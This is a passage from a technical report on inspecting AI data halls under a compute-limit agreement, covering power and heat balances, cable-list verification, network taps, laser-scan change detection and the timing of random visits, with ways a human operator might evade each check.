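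Balances for the rows cover only what is connected to the busways, so they would not include a hidden rack that takes its power directly from the main switchgear. Inspectors could trace all the cables at the switchgear by eye, because there are far fewer there than in the rows.

The readings must also cover the same period. If all 160 racks rose from 135 to 155 kilowatts between two readings, the hall's load would rise by 3.2 MW, more than the 14 hidden racks would draw. Inspectors should therefore compare the energy used over the same hours rather than single power readings.

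Batteries also affect how long that period should be. The storage that NVIDIA describes in its GB300 power supplies holds 65 joules per accelerator, enough to run a rack for less than a twentieth of a second, so it makes no difference here. The UPS batteries hold much more, about 1.7 MWh if they can run all the example hall's racks for five minutes. Over one hour, charging or discharging them could shift the balance by 1.7 MW and hide a large load. Over a day, the same energy averages only about 72 kW, and over a week about 10 kW. Without another source of power, the 14 hidden racks and their cooling would empty the batteries in less than 50 minutes.

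The balance needs only totals, so it is simpler than using the chips' power draw to infer what they are computing, which Scher and Thiergart consider difficult.

### How an operator could defeat the balance

An operator could label a circuit to hidden racks as a chiller or pump. If inspectors counted the power on its meter as cooling, the measured totals would still add up. With 14 hidden racks, the hall's apparent PUE would rise from 1.2 to about 1.3, which would not look unusual because 1.3 is typical of a good new building in the survey by Donnellan and colleagues. Inspectors would have to compare the reading with this hall's own cooling design and follow the circuit to see whether it ends at a chiller. They could also check the circuit's readings from cold nights, when chillers usually need less power but computers do not.

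The operator could also tamper with the meters. A current transformer might reduce 4,000 amperes to 5, and the meter then multiplies its reading by 800 to recover the true value. If someone set the multiplier to 720, the meter would read 10 per cent low and hide 2.5 MW of a 25 MW supply. Rack meters that all read 10 per cent high would have a similar effect, because the power balance would overstate the declared racks' consumption by 2.1 MW.

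Inspectors can guard against this by comparing the current transformer's nameplate with the meter's settings, and by clamping their own meter around the cables. They could test a random sample of the racks. They could then seal the meters, or install ones that both sides have examined. Baker and colleagues recommend extensive vetting of sensors like these, partly to protect the operator's secrets, and say the sensors still need to be designed or selected.

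The utility's billing meter gives a useful second reading because the utility loses money if the meter reads low. But Koopmanschap and Barten note that power monitoring depends on the utility's cooperation. If the government owns the utility and wants to hide the computers, the meter offers little extra assurance.

A supply that never passes through the meter is harder to detect. Racks with their own generator, or with a cable from the building next door, add nothing to either side of the balance, so the result would look normal however accurate the meters are. Inspectors would have to find the cable or other traces of the supply. A diesel generator burns about a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so running 14 hidden racks and their cooling would take some 13,000 litres a day. Deliveries on that scale would be hard to explain as fuel for backup tests. A gas generator would avoid the deliveries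 but need a pipe, and the gas supplier might have its own meter.

### Checking the heat

Inspectors can also look for unmetered racks by measuring the heat that the cooling water carries away. The calculation is the same as in the desk review, but it uses measured flows and temperatures instead of declared ones.

If 14 hidden racks used the same loop as the declared ones, they would add 1.82 MW of heat. At the example hall's flow of about 500 litres a second, the water would warm by about 10.9 degrees instead of 10. If the pumps kept the rise at 10 degrees, the flow would increase to about 540 litres a second. Either change would appear even if the racks' electricity bypassed every meter.

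The measurement has to include heat removed by air. Lenovo Press estimates that a GB300 rack gives about 90 per cent of its heat to liquid and 10 per cent to air. In Vertiv's 2024 plan, which includes support racks and network equipment, air removes 28 per cent of the heat. If the air-cooling units use a separate water loop, a meter on the liquid-cooling loop alone would miss that heat. Inspectors should meter the loops after they join, or measure each loop and add the results.

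Suppose the measured loop in the example hall carries nearly all the racks' heat and the heat meter has an error of 2 per cent, or 416 kilowatts. Combined with the 208-kilowatt error in the rack meters, this gives about 465 kilowatts, so the alarm would start at twice that, 930 kilowatts, or about the power of seven racks. Misreading a 10-degree temperature rise by a tenth of a degree changes the measured heat by 1 per cent. Heat from pumps and electrical equipment on the same loop would add to the uncertainty unless inspectors measured it separately.

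The heat check is therefore no more sensitive than the electrical balance. It is useful mainly because it can catch a supply that bypasses the electricity meters. To evade both checks, an operator would have to give the hidden racks their own cooling as well as their own power. Inspectors could look for the pipes of a second cooling system when they check the building's openings.

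## Comparing the network diagram with the installed cables

A hidden rack uses power and gives off heat, so inspectors can look for it with meters. An extra cable adds at most a few tens of watts at its ends, far too little to show up in a power balance. The operator may not need a hidden room either, and could break a limit on training by using the cable to join two groups of declared accelerators that the agreement keeps apart. To find such a cable, inspectors have to compare the installed network with the declared topology link by link.

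### The topology as a graph

A data hall's network can be described as a graph, which is a set of points joined in pairs by lines. The points are the ports on servers, switches and routers, and the lines are the cables. Each port takes one cable, so the declared topology is a list of port pairs. If inspectors cannot find a listed pair in the hall, the entry is false or outdated, and any connected pair missing from the list is an undeclared link.

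Operators already use such lists to check their own wiring. NVIDIA's Cable Validation Tool reads one from a file and compares it with the installed network. In a sample file from NVIDIA, each line gives a port, the speed of its link, and the device and port at the other end. A link between two switches should therefore appear twice, once under each switch. The sample has two such links, but one of them appears only once. NVIDIA probably shortened the file for the manual, but analysts should ask about a missing entry like this in a real declaration.

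An operator can also generate the file from the running network. A file exported the day before a visit would match the installed cables, including any added the previous week. The inspectorate should therefore compare each new file with the last one and with the design.

The list has to identify each device by serial number and position, because checking only the network's shape could miss a substituted rack. *A3* (2020), a paper on finding wiring faults in data centres, describes an earlier system that tests whether the installed network and the blueprint are isomorphic, meaning they have the same shape, ignoring names. This test suits engineers who want the network to work. But most data-centre networks are highly symmetric, so an operator could connect a rack in a hidden room in place of a declared one without changing the shape.

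Inspectors would treat a link differently depending on whether it stays inside a rack, joins two racks or leaves the building. Links inside a rack are the most numerous. In a reference design by Cisco (2026), each of the 18 switch chips in a rack connects to all 72 accelerators, giving at least 1,296 connections per rack and about 207,000 in the example hall. Tracing each one would be impractical, but they usually arrive as part of the rack. Inspectors could instead confirm that the rack is the declared model and that no cable runs from its internal switches to another rack.

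Each of the 18 server trays in Cisco's design has four network cards for traffic between racks, one for each accelerator, and a fifth for traffic to storage, users and the outside world. Technicians install the cables for these cards on site, and most of the checks below concern those cables.

Links out of the building are few but can be fast. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, a design guide for its B300 systems, recommends at least two 100-gigabit links to the customer's network. Among other things, the cluster's management software uses these links to reach outside code repositories and data sources. Together they could carry a one-terabyte model out of the hall in 40 seconds.

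In the same design, the management networks run over shared Ethernet switches, and only software keeps them apart. A diagram that shows them as separate networks would fairly describe how the traffic flows, but not how the cables are connected. The declaration should show the physical connections, because the operator can change the software settings in seconds.

### Counting the ports

The compute network carries traffic between accelerators. In the example hall, it uses 64-port switches. Two layers of these switches could connect only 2,048 accelerators at full speed, so the hall needs three layers. Each leaf switch connects to 32 accelerators below it and has 32 links to the spine layer above. Each spine switch has 32 links down to the leaf layer and 32 up to the core layer. The core switches use all 64 ports to connect to the spine. All figures are illustrative.

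| Equipment | Number | Ports facing down | Ports facing up | Total ports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 11,520 | – | 11,520 | 11,520 |
| Leaf switches | 360 | 11,520 | 11,520 | 23,040 |
| Spine switches | 360 | 11,520 | 11,520 | 23,040 |
| Core switches | 180 | 11,520 | – | 11,520 |

The hall has 900 switches and three sets of 11,520 links, or 34,560 in all. Their 69,120 ends should match the total number of ports:

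2 × 34,560 = (900 × 64) + 11,520 = 69,120

If the operator's list gives a different total, it contains a mistake or leaves something out.

Real networks do not all follow this pattern, so analysts need to know the design before they can tell whether a switch or port total is right. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* for the older GB200 systems lists 512 leaf, 384 spine and 144 core switches for 9,216 accelerators, which is more switches than the example hall has, for fewer accelerators. Another design in the same document splits the network into two planes that share no switches, which allows a larger cluster with only two layers. Cisco also describes a two-plane version, in which each rack has 72 ports on each plane. This would give the example hall 23,040 accelerator ports instead of 11,520.

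They also need an agreed definition of a port. The Cisco switch has 64 sockets, each of which can serve as one 800-gigabit port or two 400-gigabit ports. A cable that splits in two has one plug at the switch and two at the other end, so the number of plugs would no longer be twice the number of cables. It would be simpler to count every connection as a separate link and record which links share a socket.

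Port counts cannot detect swapped cables. In *A3*'s example, a technician unplugs cables 1–6 and 5–4 and connects 1–5 and 4–6 instead. The new arrangement uses the same ports and the same number of cables but connects different devices. In a data hall, a swap like this could join two groups of accelerators without changing any total.

### Evidence from the switches

Inspectors can learn where a cable goes by reading the switches' reports, tracing the cable, or testing it with light. They would want to combine these methods because the operator controls each to a different degree.

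| Method | What it reveals | Who controls it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour reports | The device and port at the far end of every reporting link | The operator, who runs the switches | The operator can falsify them |
| Physical tracing | The route and both ends of one cable | The inspectors, with help from the operator's technicians | It is slow, and crowded trays hide cables |
| Optical testing | The length, joints and losses of one fibre | The inspectors, if they bring the instrument | It does not identify the device at the far end |

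Neighbour reports come from messages that network devices exchange. On Ethernet, a device can regularly send its name and port number to the device at the other end of the cable. On InfiniBand, another type of network common in AI clusters, software maps the whole network. *A High-Performance Design, Implementation, Deployment, and Evaluation of The Slim Fly Network* (2023) describes scripts that compare this map with the planned list of links. The scripts find missing, broken and wrongly connected cables, and technicians can run them while still wiring the cluster.

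To use NVIDIA's tool, the operator installs a small program on every switch and server. The program checks the links every ten seconds and reports any change. The tool gives separate warnings for cables that go to the wrong device, cables that go to the wrong port, and cables that are missing from the list. NVIDIA says the tool can handle more than 100,000 ports, which would be enough for the example hall's compute network.

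This makes neighbour reports by far the easiest way to check all 34,560 links. But the operator owns the switches, installs the reporting programs and supplies the list. It could hide a link by altering a switch's software to report the port as empty or name a false neighbour. Inspectors can use the reports to find honest mistakes and to see what the operator claims, but the reports are not enough on their own as evidence against the operator.

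Reports can have gaps even when nobody has falsified them. NVIDIA's tool does not test the fast links inside a rack for wrong connections. If a device does not identify itself, the tool can only report an unknown neighbour. NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Cable Validation* describes another procedure, still experimental, that checks that each device has the expected neighbours but does not verify traffic flows.

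Many devices on campus camera networks do not identify themselves, because the cameras and the cheapest switches do not answer management queries. De Sousa (2026), in *B.O.D.Y*, proposes inferring these devices from other signs, such as the power they draw through the network cable. His system keeps any address it cannot identify as a named point on the map, for a technician to investigate on site. Inspectors could treat unknown neighbours in a data hall the same way.

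### Tracing and testing a cable

To trace a cable, inspectors choose a port, follow the cable from it through the trays and read the label at the other end. If the bundle is too dense to follow by eye, a technician can unplug the cable and shine visible light into it while an inspector checks whether the light arrives at the declared far end. The inspectors should choose the cable and watch both ends, because a technician who knew which port they expected the light to reach could shine it into a different fibre.

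Unplugging a cable may interrupt an expensive training run. This is less of a problem in a two-plane network, where work can continue at half the bandwidth if a cable fails, according to NVIDIA's guide. In other halls, inspectors could do most of their tracing during planned maintenance.

An optical time-domain reflectometer measures a fibre from one end. It sends in a short pulse of light and records the faint light that returns from the glass and from each joint. If the light returns after time t, the joint is at distance

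d = ct / 2n

where c is the speed of light in a vacuum and n is the refractive index of the glass, about 1.47. A reflection after 500 billionths of a second comes from about 51 metres away.

Suppose the declared route from a rack to its switch is 30 metres long but the fibre measures 55 metres. The installer may have used a standard length and coiled the excess, in which case the coil should be in the tray. If there is no coil, the cable may detour through another room. A joint 12 metres along, where the drawings show no connector, would also need an explanation.

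A test of this kind might reveal an optical splitter, a glass component that sends part of the light down a second fibre. Splitters do not send messages, so they never appear in neighbour reports. One that diverts half the light weakens the signal by 3 decibels, and NVIDIA's tool warns when the power received differs from the power sent by more than that. A splitter that diverted a tenth of the light would cause a loss of about 0.5 decibels, too little to trigger the warning. The reflectometer could detect such a loss, but an ordinary connector can cause a similar one, so inspectors would have to look at the fibre at that point.

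The test does not work on copper cables, or on optical cables whose transceivers (the components that convert between light and electrical signals) are permanently attached. It also cannot distinguish between two parallel fibres of the same length. Operators would probably want to examine any instrument that inspectors plug into their network.

### How many links to trace

Inspectors could not trace all 34,560 links during an ordinary visit, so they would take a random sample. The formula for opening prefabricated modules applies here too, with N entries on the list, of which k are false. When k is small compared with N, the number of links n that inspectors must trace to have a probability P of finding at least one false entry is approximately

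n ≈ (N − (k − 1)/2) × (1 − (1 − P)^(1/k))

The table gives the results for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. The times assume that a team takes five minutes per link.

| False entries on the list | Links to trace | Time for one team |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 102 | 9 hours |
| 100 | about 1,020 | 85 hours |
| 10 | about 8,950 | 750 hours |
| 1 | 32,832 | 2,740 hours |

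Four teams working eight hours a day could trace 1,020 links in under three days, but 8,950 would take them more than three weeks. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to deter an operator from falsifying the list on a large scale, but a poor way to find a handful of false entries.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* uses a simpler formula for the chance of detection, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the share of false items and n is the sample size. It gives a sample of about 1,034 links for 100 false entries and about 10,350 for 10. These samples are larger because the formula allows inspectors to pick the same item twice. The difference is negligible for the smaller sample but about 1,400 links for the larger one.

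The calculation depends on the operator being unable to predict the sample. Inspectors should draw the sample only after they receive the final list, and then check it quickly, because a technician can correct a false connection in a minute.

For some rules, even one false entry matters. A single 400-gigabit link carries 16 times what the MIRI draft allows between two separate clusters. In such cases, inspectors would do better to concentrate on the boundaries the rule depends on. Suppose an agreement divided the example hall into 20 groups of eight racks and allowed each group ten slow links to the outside. One team could trace all 200 of those cables in about 17 hours. It would then check the edge of each group for any other cables crossing it, and sample the links inside the groups more lightly.

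Honest records also contain errors. A technician who replaces a faulty cable may use the neighbouring port and forget to update the list. De Sousa calls the documentation of physical wiring "notoriously stale", but he is writing about campus camera networks, and the records for a large AI cluster are probably better. If 0.5 per cent of the example hall's entries were wrong for innocent reasons, the list would have about 173 errors, and a sample of 1,020 would include about five of them.

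If the operator had also falsified 100 entries, the same sample would contain about three of them, for a total of about eight errors. But a hall with no falsified entries would still produce eight or more errors about one time in seven, so the count alone is weak evidence of falsification. Inspectors would also have to look at what each wrong connection does. A cable in the next port of the same switch is probably a mistake, while one that joins two separate groups needs a much better explanation. The 0.5 per cent error rate is only an assumption, so an inspectorate should measure the normal rate in trial halls before it decides what to treat as suspicious.

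### Cables that are not on the list

A sample drawn from the list can reveal false entries but not cables that the operator left off. Inspectors could trace every declared link and still miss an undeclared fibre in the same tray. They therefore also have to look for cables in the hall and check that each one they find is on the list.

Switch ports are the easiest place to start. NVIDIA advises customers who buy less than a full unit of its B300 system to install the switches and the cables between them for the whole unit and leave the unused part empty, so spare ports are normal. But if the example hall had space for another eight racks, its leaf switches would have 576 empty ports, and those switches would already be connected to the rest of the network. An operator could use 576 more cables to connect eight racks in a hidden room to the cluster at full speed.

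Inspectors can see at a glance whether a port has a cable in it, so they could check all 576 ports in an hour or two. They should look at the switch itself, because its software might report an occupied port as empty. They should also look for undeclared switches, since one with 64 ports could connect 32 accelerators and still have 32 ports for links to the rest of the network.

A cable between two undeclared devices would not connect to any declared port. To find one, inspectors could count the cables at random points along the cable trays and compare the counts with the declared routes. This works better for small bundles, because a count of several hundred fibres could easily be wrong by a few. The numbered wall openings are useful checkpoints because cables there are usually closer together and easier to count than in the open hall.

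### Optical circuit switches

In most networks, someone has to move a cable to change the physical topology, but an optical circuit switch lets software change it. The switch has many fibres on each side and, in a common design, tiny mirrors that steer light from one fibre to another. Tilting the mirrors can directly connect two previously unconnected devices within a fraction of a second. Google has built some of its AI clusters with these switches, partly so that it can rearrange the network around failed equipment.

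Optical switches make neighbour reports less informative. Light passes straight through them, so the devices on either side report each other as direct neighbours and the optical switch never appears. The reports are correct at the time, but the connections may be different an hour later. An undeclared optical switch could go unnoticed until an inspector followed the fibre to it.

Listing every possible topology would be hopeless. A switch with 64 fibres on each side can connect them in 64 × 63 × 62 × … × 1 ways, a number with 90 digits. The operator could instead declare:

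- the device and port at the other end of every fibre attached to the switch
- which pairs of fibres the software may connect, and which it may not
- the connections in use on the date of the declaration
- where the switch records each change, and who can alter that record

Analysts could then treat every pair of fibres that the switch can connect as a possible link, and check whether any of those links would break the agreement. If one would, a promise not to use it is weak evidence, because the operator controls the software. Attaching the fibres of separate groups to separate optical switches would be safer, because no setting of the mirrors could then join the groups. Inspectors could check this by tracing the fixed cables, without trusting the software or its records. But the operator would lose some of the flexibility it bought the switches for.

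### Network taps need a complete link map

Proposals for monitoring what accelerators compute depend on the same map. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, Naci Cankaya of MIRI proposes drawing a boundary around a group of accelerators and placing a network tap on the links that cross it. The tap copies the traffic and sends the inspectorate only hashes, short codes that would no longer match if anyone changed the data. The inspectorate later picks some hashes at random. The operator supplies the data behind them to a secure set of computers on site, which repeat the calculations and check that they were allowed.

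The design assumes that the operator can communicate with the accelerators only through the tapped links. Cankaya leaves secure installation out of scope and relies on access controls, guards and inspections to ensure correct wiring. Guards and cameras can help keep an installation unchanged, but someone must first check that it was wired correctly.

The taps have to cover every link with one end inside the boundary and the other outside. If the map omits one of these links, the traffic on it is never hashed. Random checks of the recorded traffic cannot reveal the omission, however many the inspectorate makes, just as sampling the declared list cannot reveal an unlisted cable. By Cankaya's formula, 3,000 successful checks would give 95 per cent confidence that no more than 0.1 per cent of the records are false, but only for traffic that passed through a tap.

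A fibre missing from the diagram would also matter far more than the subtler leaks that the design tries to block, such as radio signals or signals on the power lines. Cankaya thinks these leaks can be kept below a few kilobits per second. A 400-gigabit-per-second fibre carries 100 million times as much data as a 4-kilobit-per-second leak.

Where to draw the boundary depends on what the inspectorate wants to monitor. For computers that answer users' queries, Cankaya suggests groups of a few hundred accelerators, small enough that the very fast traffic stays inside. Eight racks in the example hall would make a group of 576. But the hall's compute network joins all the racks, and if each group included its own leaf switches, 576 fast links would run from each group to the spine. The operator would have to disconnect those links or put taps on them, and the taps would have to handle far more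 data than Cankaya wants them to. To monitor training, the inspectorate might have to draw the boundary around the whole cluster. Far fewer links would cross it, but the taps would not record any traffic inside it.

Baker and colleagues consider taps much closer to the chips, on every server or even every accelerator. Inspectors could then check each server and its tap separately, so they would depend less on a map of the whole hall. But tapping the links between accelerators inside a rack would be very difficult, since they are proprietary and carry terabytes per second. The rack may therefore be the smallest practical unit. With 72 cables to the compute network and at least 18 for other traffic, each rack would need about 90 taps, and the example hall's 160 racks would need about 14,400. Inspectors would still have to confirm that no other cable left any rack.

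## Keeping the record true as the hall changes

The floor plan, power diagram and cable list are correct on the day inspectors finish checking them. After that, technicians replace failed parts, move cables and eventually remove whole rows of racks. If nobody updates the record, inspectors will find hundreds of differences on their next visit and have no way to tell which ones matter.

To prevent this, the operator and the inspectorate would follow the same cycle for every significant change. They start with a reference model, the verified record that inspectors use to check for changes on later visits. The operator gives notice of the planned change, does the work and sends updated drawings and lists. Inspectors then compare these with the hall, and once they have explained every difference, the updated record becomes the new reference model.

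If the operator of the example hall replaced a row of ten 130-kilowatt racks with newer ones that draw 227 kilowatts each, the notice would list the rack positions, the breakers and busway that will carry the extra 970 kilowatts, the changes to the coolant pipes and the 720 cables to the compute network. Inspectors would then expect differences in those places, but they would ask about a new pipe in the battery room because it would not be in the notice.

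The inspectorate should keep every old model and record why it accepted each change. If it replaced the model with the latest scan, an undeclared change that inspectors overlooked once would become part of the reference, and no later comparison would reveal it.

### Onkalo, and why a data hall is harder

Nuclear inspectors have worked in a similar way since 2014 at Onkalo, Finland's underground repository for used reactor fuel. As Sanchez-Belenguer, Wolfart and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Decade of 3D Laser Scanning for Design Information Verification*, inspectors scan each new section of tunnel with a high-precision static scanner and add the result to a model of the repository. They later re-verify the tunnel with a quicker mobile scanner, comparing its data with the static model.

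The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) built a mobile scanner that fits in a backpack. *Sensor Tracking and Mapping (STeAM)* (Sanchez Belenguer, Taddei and colleagues, 2018) reports that it takes 12 laser scans a second while the inspector walks. A tablet shows surfaces that match the reference model in green and new ones in red. In one tunnel, the rock is green and a fire door that builders added after the reference scan is red. The scanner needs no satellite positioning, which would not work at Onkalo's depth of 450 metres. In Euronews' *Nuclear inspection 3D scanner for easier checks at underground site* (2018), the JRC's project leader called the live map the system's main innovation.

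These accounts come largely from the people who developed or used the system, which the JRC also licenses commercially. They are good evidence that inspectors can work this way for a decade, but weaker evidence of how often inspectors would miss a change.

A tunnel is also easier to check than a data hall because its rock walls stay where they are. Onkalo's operator expects to dig about 100 disposal tunnels over a century, each up to 350 metres long and about 3.5 metres wide, according to World Nuclear News' *First five disposal tunnels excavated at Finnish repository*. An undeclared side tunnel would change their shape considerably. Workers will eventually fill the tunnels with clay. The JRC has also used laser scanning in uranium stores, but *The Application of 3D Laser Scanning Techniques for the Efficient Safeguarding* describes these as "fairly static" too.

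If the operator of the example hall replaced each rack after four years, it would replace 40 a year. A quarter of the racks would then differ from a year-old model of the hall for innocent reasons. Some important changes would barely alter the hall's shape. For example, an operator could install faster accelerators in an old cabinet or move a cable to the next port.

Separate records of the building and its contents would therefore make sense. A scan suits walls, floors, openings, main pipes and switchgear, which should stay the same for years. Lists of serial numbers, positions and ports would be more useful for racks, accelerators and cables. An unexpected new wall would then stand out even in a year when the operator replaced half the racks.

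### How software compares two scans

The software first has to line up the new scan with the reference model. In a common method, called iterative closest point, it pairs each point p in the new scan with the closest point q in the model. It then finds the rotation R and shift t that minimise the total squared distance between the pairs:

Σ |Rp + t − q|²

The software pairs the points again from the new position and repeats the calculation until the total stops falling. It can then measure the distance from each new point to the nearest point in the model, and colour the new point red if that distance exceeds a threshold.

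Comparing each point in the new scan with the model shows added equipment more clearly than removed equipment. If the operator removes a rack, the new scan has no points where it stood. Software should therefore also look for parts of the model with no scan points near them. Some of these gaps will occur because an open door or a technician blocked the scanner's view.

Inspectors can use different scanners for the two visits and scan from different positions, but *Change detection and deformation analysis using static and mobile laser scanning* points out that the errors of both scans affect the result. If the static reference has an error of 3 millimetres, the mobile scan has an error of 30 millimetres, and the errors are independent, the combined error is √(3² + 30²), or about 30 millimetres, almost all of it from the mobile scan.

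With the threshold at 60 millimetres, twice the combined error, a new wall or rack would be obvious, but a 25-millimetre conduit fixed flat against a wall would stay green. If the errors were normally distributed, about 5 per cent of the points in an unchanged hall would still turn red. That is a great many in a cloud of millions, so inspectors should look for clusters of red points and ignore isolated ones.

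### False changes from drift

A mobile scanner works out its position by lining up each scan with the ones before it. Every small error carries over into the next position, and the accumulated error is called drift. If the scanner's estimated direction is off by a tenth of a degree, it will place a wall 60 metres away about 10 centimetres out of position. When inspectors compare the scan with a correct reference model, the wall appears to have moved.

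Keitaanniemi, Rönnholm and colleagues measured this effect in a university building in Finland (*Drift analysis and sectional post-processing of indoor simultaneous localization and mapping*, 2023). They scanned about 950 square metres with a static scanner and again with a handheld mobile one. The static scan needed 63 positions and took three and a half hours, while the mobile scan took ten minutes at a slow walk. At the same rate, a mobile scan of the example hall would take about 25 minutes, compared with the roughly eight hours estimated earlier for a static scan. Rows of racks would probably slow the mobile scan down.

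The mobile scan drifted by as much as 10.6 centimetres, mostly vertically, and the error was largest in the middle of the route. Such an error is hard to notice without a reference, because each small room still has the right shape and size. But the gaps between rooms, which inspectors use to look for hidden spaces, may be wrong. Inspectors should therefore use static scans for the first model and mobile scans only for later checks.

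When inspectors return to a place they have already scanned, the software can correct for drift by spreading the mismatch between the two passes along the route. The JRC's software can also lock static scans in position and fit the mobile data around them. In a data hall, the software could match a scan to the wrong aisle because the rows of racks are identical, so inspectors might need to put numbered targets on the walls and columns.

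Keitaanniemi and colleagues reduced the error from 10.6 centimetres to 0.2 by dividing the scan into sections of about 30 seconds and fitting each to parts of the static scan. The software could bend each section slightly as well as move it, which would be risky in an inspection because bending a new scan to match an old one could also hide a real change. Inspectors should choose the fitting areas themselves, using only columns or outer walls whose positions they have measured separately.

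### Cheaper sensors and tools for inspectors

Hall and Duchene (2015) argue in *New Tools for Facility Change Detection through 3D-Sensing for IAEA Safeguards* that the IAEA makes little use of laser scanners because they are cumbersome and expensive. Duchene (2016) tested a Microsoft Kinect, a mass-market depth camera, for his dissertation, *Adopting 3D Time-of-Flight Sensing Technology for Design Information Verification in International Safeguards*. He scanned an assembly of pipes with the Kinect and a laser scanner, altered it in several ways and scanned it again. Both instruments detected multiple changes, and the Kinect could detect changes of about a centimetre. But the Kinect worked only at limited distances, so in a data hall it would suit a single cabinet or pipe junction better than a 60-metre room.

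Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, tested three ways of measuring plastic pipes 6 to 11 centimetres in diameter: a laser scanner, a handheld structured-light sensor and photogrammetry. The structured-light sensor projects a pattern and calculates shapes from how the pattern distorts. Photogrammetry builds a model from ordinary photographs. The table gives the results from Brost, Little and colleagues (2018), in *Eyes On the Ground*.

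| Method | Pipes found | Largest error in diameter |
|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner | 6 of 6 | 8 mm on white pipes, 2 mm on black |
| Structured light | 4 of 6 | 35 mm |
| Photogrammetry, plain pipes | None, from 101 photographs | – |
| Photogrammetry, pipes wrapped in newspaper | 3 of 3 | Less than 1 mm |

Photogrammetry failed on the plain pipes because the software matches visible details between photographs, and a smooth pipe has almost none. Wrapping the pipes in newspaper solved this, but doing so for every coolant pipe in a data hall would be impractical. The 35-millimetre structured-light error made a 60-millimetre pipe appear only about 25 millimetres wide. An inspector who relied on that figure would badly underestimate how much coolant the pipe could carry. Brost and colleagues call these results preliminary and think better technique might improve the structured-light ones.

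Their original, more ambitious aim was a device that would measure an unfamiliar machine and suggest what it was for. They concluded that this was not feasible because inspectors lack the time for complex scans, operators may forbid some measurements, and the important parts are often inside a casing. Measurements also proved to be of little use without a model to compare them with.

They turned instead to an "inspector's assistant", a handheld scanner and tablet that would link photographs, notes and tasks to places in a model of the facility. It was still an early prototype when the project ended, and no inspector had tried it in the field. The idea would suit a data hall well, since an inspector at a rack could see its declared breaker, ports and recent changes on one screen.

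### Which changes need notice

Jung and colleagues explain that the IAEA's scanning software lets an inspector set a minimum distance and then lists everything that has moved further. But distance is a poor guide to importance in a data hall, where a stepladder carried across the room would rank far above a new fibre.

Inspectors could account for most differences before investigating. Software can filter out people and carts that moved during the scan. Inspectors would then match the remaining differences to the operator's notices and dismiss any caused by objects on an agreed list of movable items. Any differences still left would need an explanation.

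For this to work, both sides have to agree in advance which changes require notice. That choice should depend on whether a change could help the operator break the agreement and whether inspectors could still check it afterwards. The classes below are a proposal for a data hall.

| Class | Examples | Suggested deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Notify before | New walls or openings, power feeds, generators, cooling branches, additional or more powerful racks, cables between separate groups, work on sealed equipment | On authorisation for building work, 14 days ahead for equipment |
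| Notify after | Replacement of a failed accelerator, switch or cable with the same type in the same position, urgent repairs | Within a week |
| No notice | Moving ladders, tools, furniture and empty packaging | None |

The 14 days match the notice that the MIRI draft requires for moving chips, but that is too long to wait for routine repairs. If 5 per cent of the example hall's accelerators failed each year, technicians would replace 576 of them, or about 11 a week. Waiting 14 days each time would leave about 22 out of use at any moment, and inspectors would learn little from the notices. The operator would only need to record the serial numbers of the failed part and its replacement, and keep the failed part until an inspector had seen it.

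An operator could try to disguise a large change as a series of repairs. The agreement could prevent this by requiring advance notice once repairs in the same row exceed a monthly limit. For urgent repairs, such as fixing a coolant leak, the operator could instead photograph the damage, start work at once and report it the same day.

### Resolving an unexplained difference

When a difference doesn't match any notice, inspectors should first check that it is real. They can scan the spot again from a fixed position, which removes most of the drift, or measure it with a tape. If the difference remains, they should record its location and size and ask the operator to leave it untouched.

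The operator's technicians may have a simple explanation, such as a repair that someone forgot to report. Inspectors would check this explanation against records made at the time, including the work order, the supplier's invoice and the door log. They would also examine the object itself. For example, an inspector can trace a new pipe to both ends even if the paperwork has disappeared.

If the explanation holds, the inspectors correct the record and note that the operator reported the change late. One late report means little, but a dozen in the same room would justify a closer look. If the operator cannot explain the difference, the inspectorate could seal the equipment or ask the operator to keep the circuit off until it can. The agreement should set a deadline for an answer, perhaps a week, after which the inspectorate would report the matter to the other parties. Without a deadline, an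 operator could stall until it no longer needed any hidden computers.

### When to visit

An operator could also make an undeclared change after one visit and reverse it before the next. If the change lasts for a fraction d of the year and inspectors make n visits on independently chosen random days, the chance that at least one visit falls during the change is

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

| Duration of the change | One visit a year | Four visits | Twelve visits |
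|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 2% | 7% | 21% |
| One month | 8% | 29% | 65% |
| Three months | 25% | 68% | 97% |
| Six months | 50% | 94% | Over 99% |

These are the chances that inspectors visit while the change is in place, but they could still overlook it. If they noticed it on 60 per cent of such visits, the probability of catching a three-month change with four visits would fall from 68 to 48 per cent.

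By the earlier calculation for the MIRI draft, one hidden rack would need a little over five months to pass the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP, and there is about a 90 per cent chance that at least one of four random visits would fall in that period. Ten hidden racks would need only 16 days, and the chance would drop to about one in six. Random visits are therefore better at catching small, slow violations than large, fast ones. But ten racks are easier to find by other means, such as a power balance, and they leave behind pipes and wall openings that take time to remove or seal.

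These checks depend on the operator not knowing the inspection dates. If inspectors came every year in the first week of March, an operator could start a three-month project the following week with no risk that a visit would catch it. Short notice causes a milder form of the same problem, because a day is long enough to unplug a fibre but probably too short to remove several liquid-cooled racks and repair the wall behind them.

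Spreading visits out can raise the chance that one falls within a temporary change. If inspectors visit on one random day in each quarter, at least one visit will fall within a three-month change about 83 per cent of the time on average, compared with 68 per cent if they pick four random days from the whole year. But after a visit early in the quarter, the operator knows that nobody will return for weeks. The inspectorate could avoid this by giving every day the same small chance of a visit, averaging four visits a year. The chance of a visit during a three-month change would then be about 63 per cent, but the operator could not use past visits to predict the next one. This method is the hardest of the three to exploit for an operator that plans its cheating around past visits.

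### What cameras and signed records add

Even with twelve visits a year, no inspector is in the hall on most days. In a May 2025 talk, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed a way to cover those days. His proposal builds on attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key to sign a statement of its identity and software version. Outsiders can check the signature to confirm, for example, that the device is a genuine NVIDIA chip with the latest security updates. Aarne would extend attestation to the whole data centre and combine it with tamper-evident cameras and access controls that third parties could verify.

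Signed equipment records could show within minutes that an accelerator had been replaced, which would keep the hardware list current without a visit. A door log could show that four people spent a night in the battery room when the operator had reported no work there. Cameras at the loading doors could show new racks arriving. Any of these could prompt a visit while the change was still in place, which would help most in catching the short violations that random visits tend to miss.

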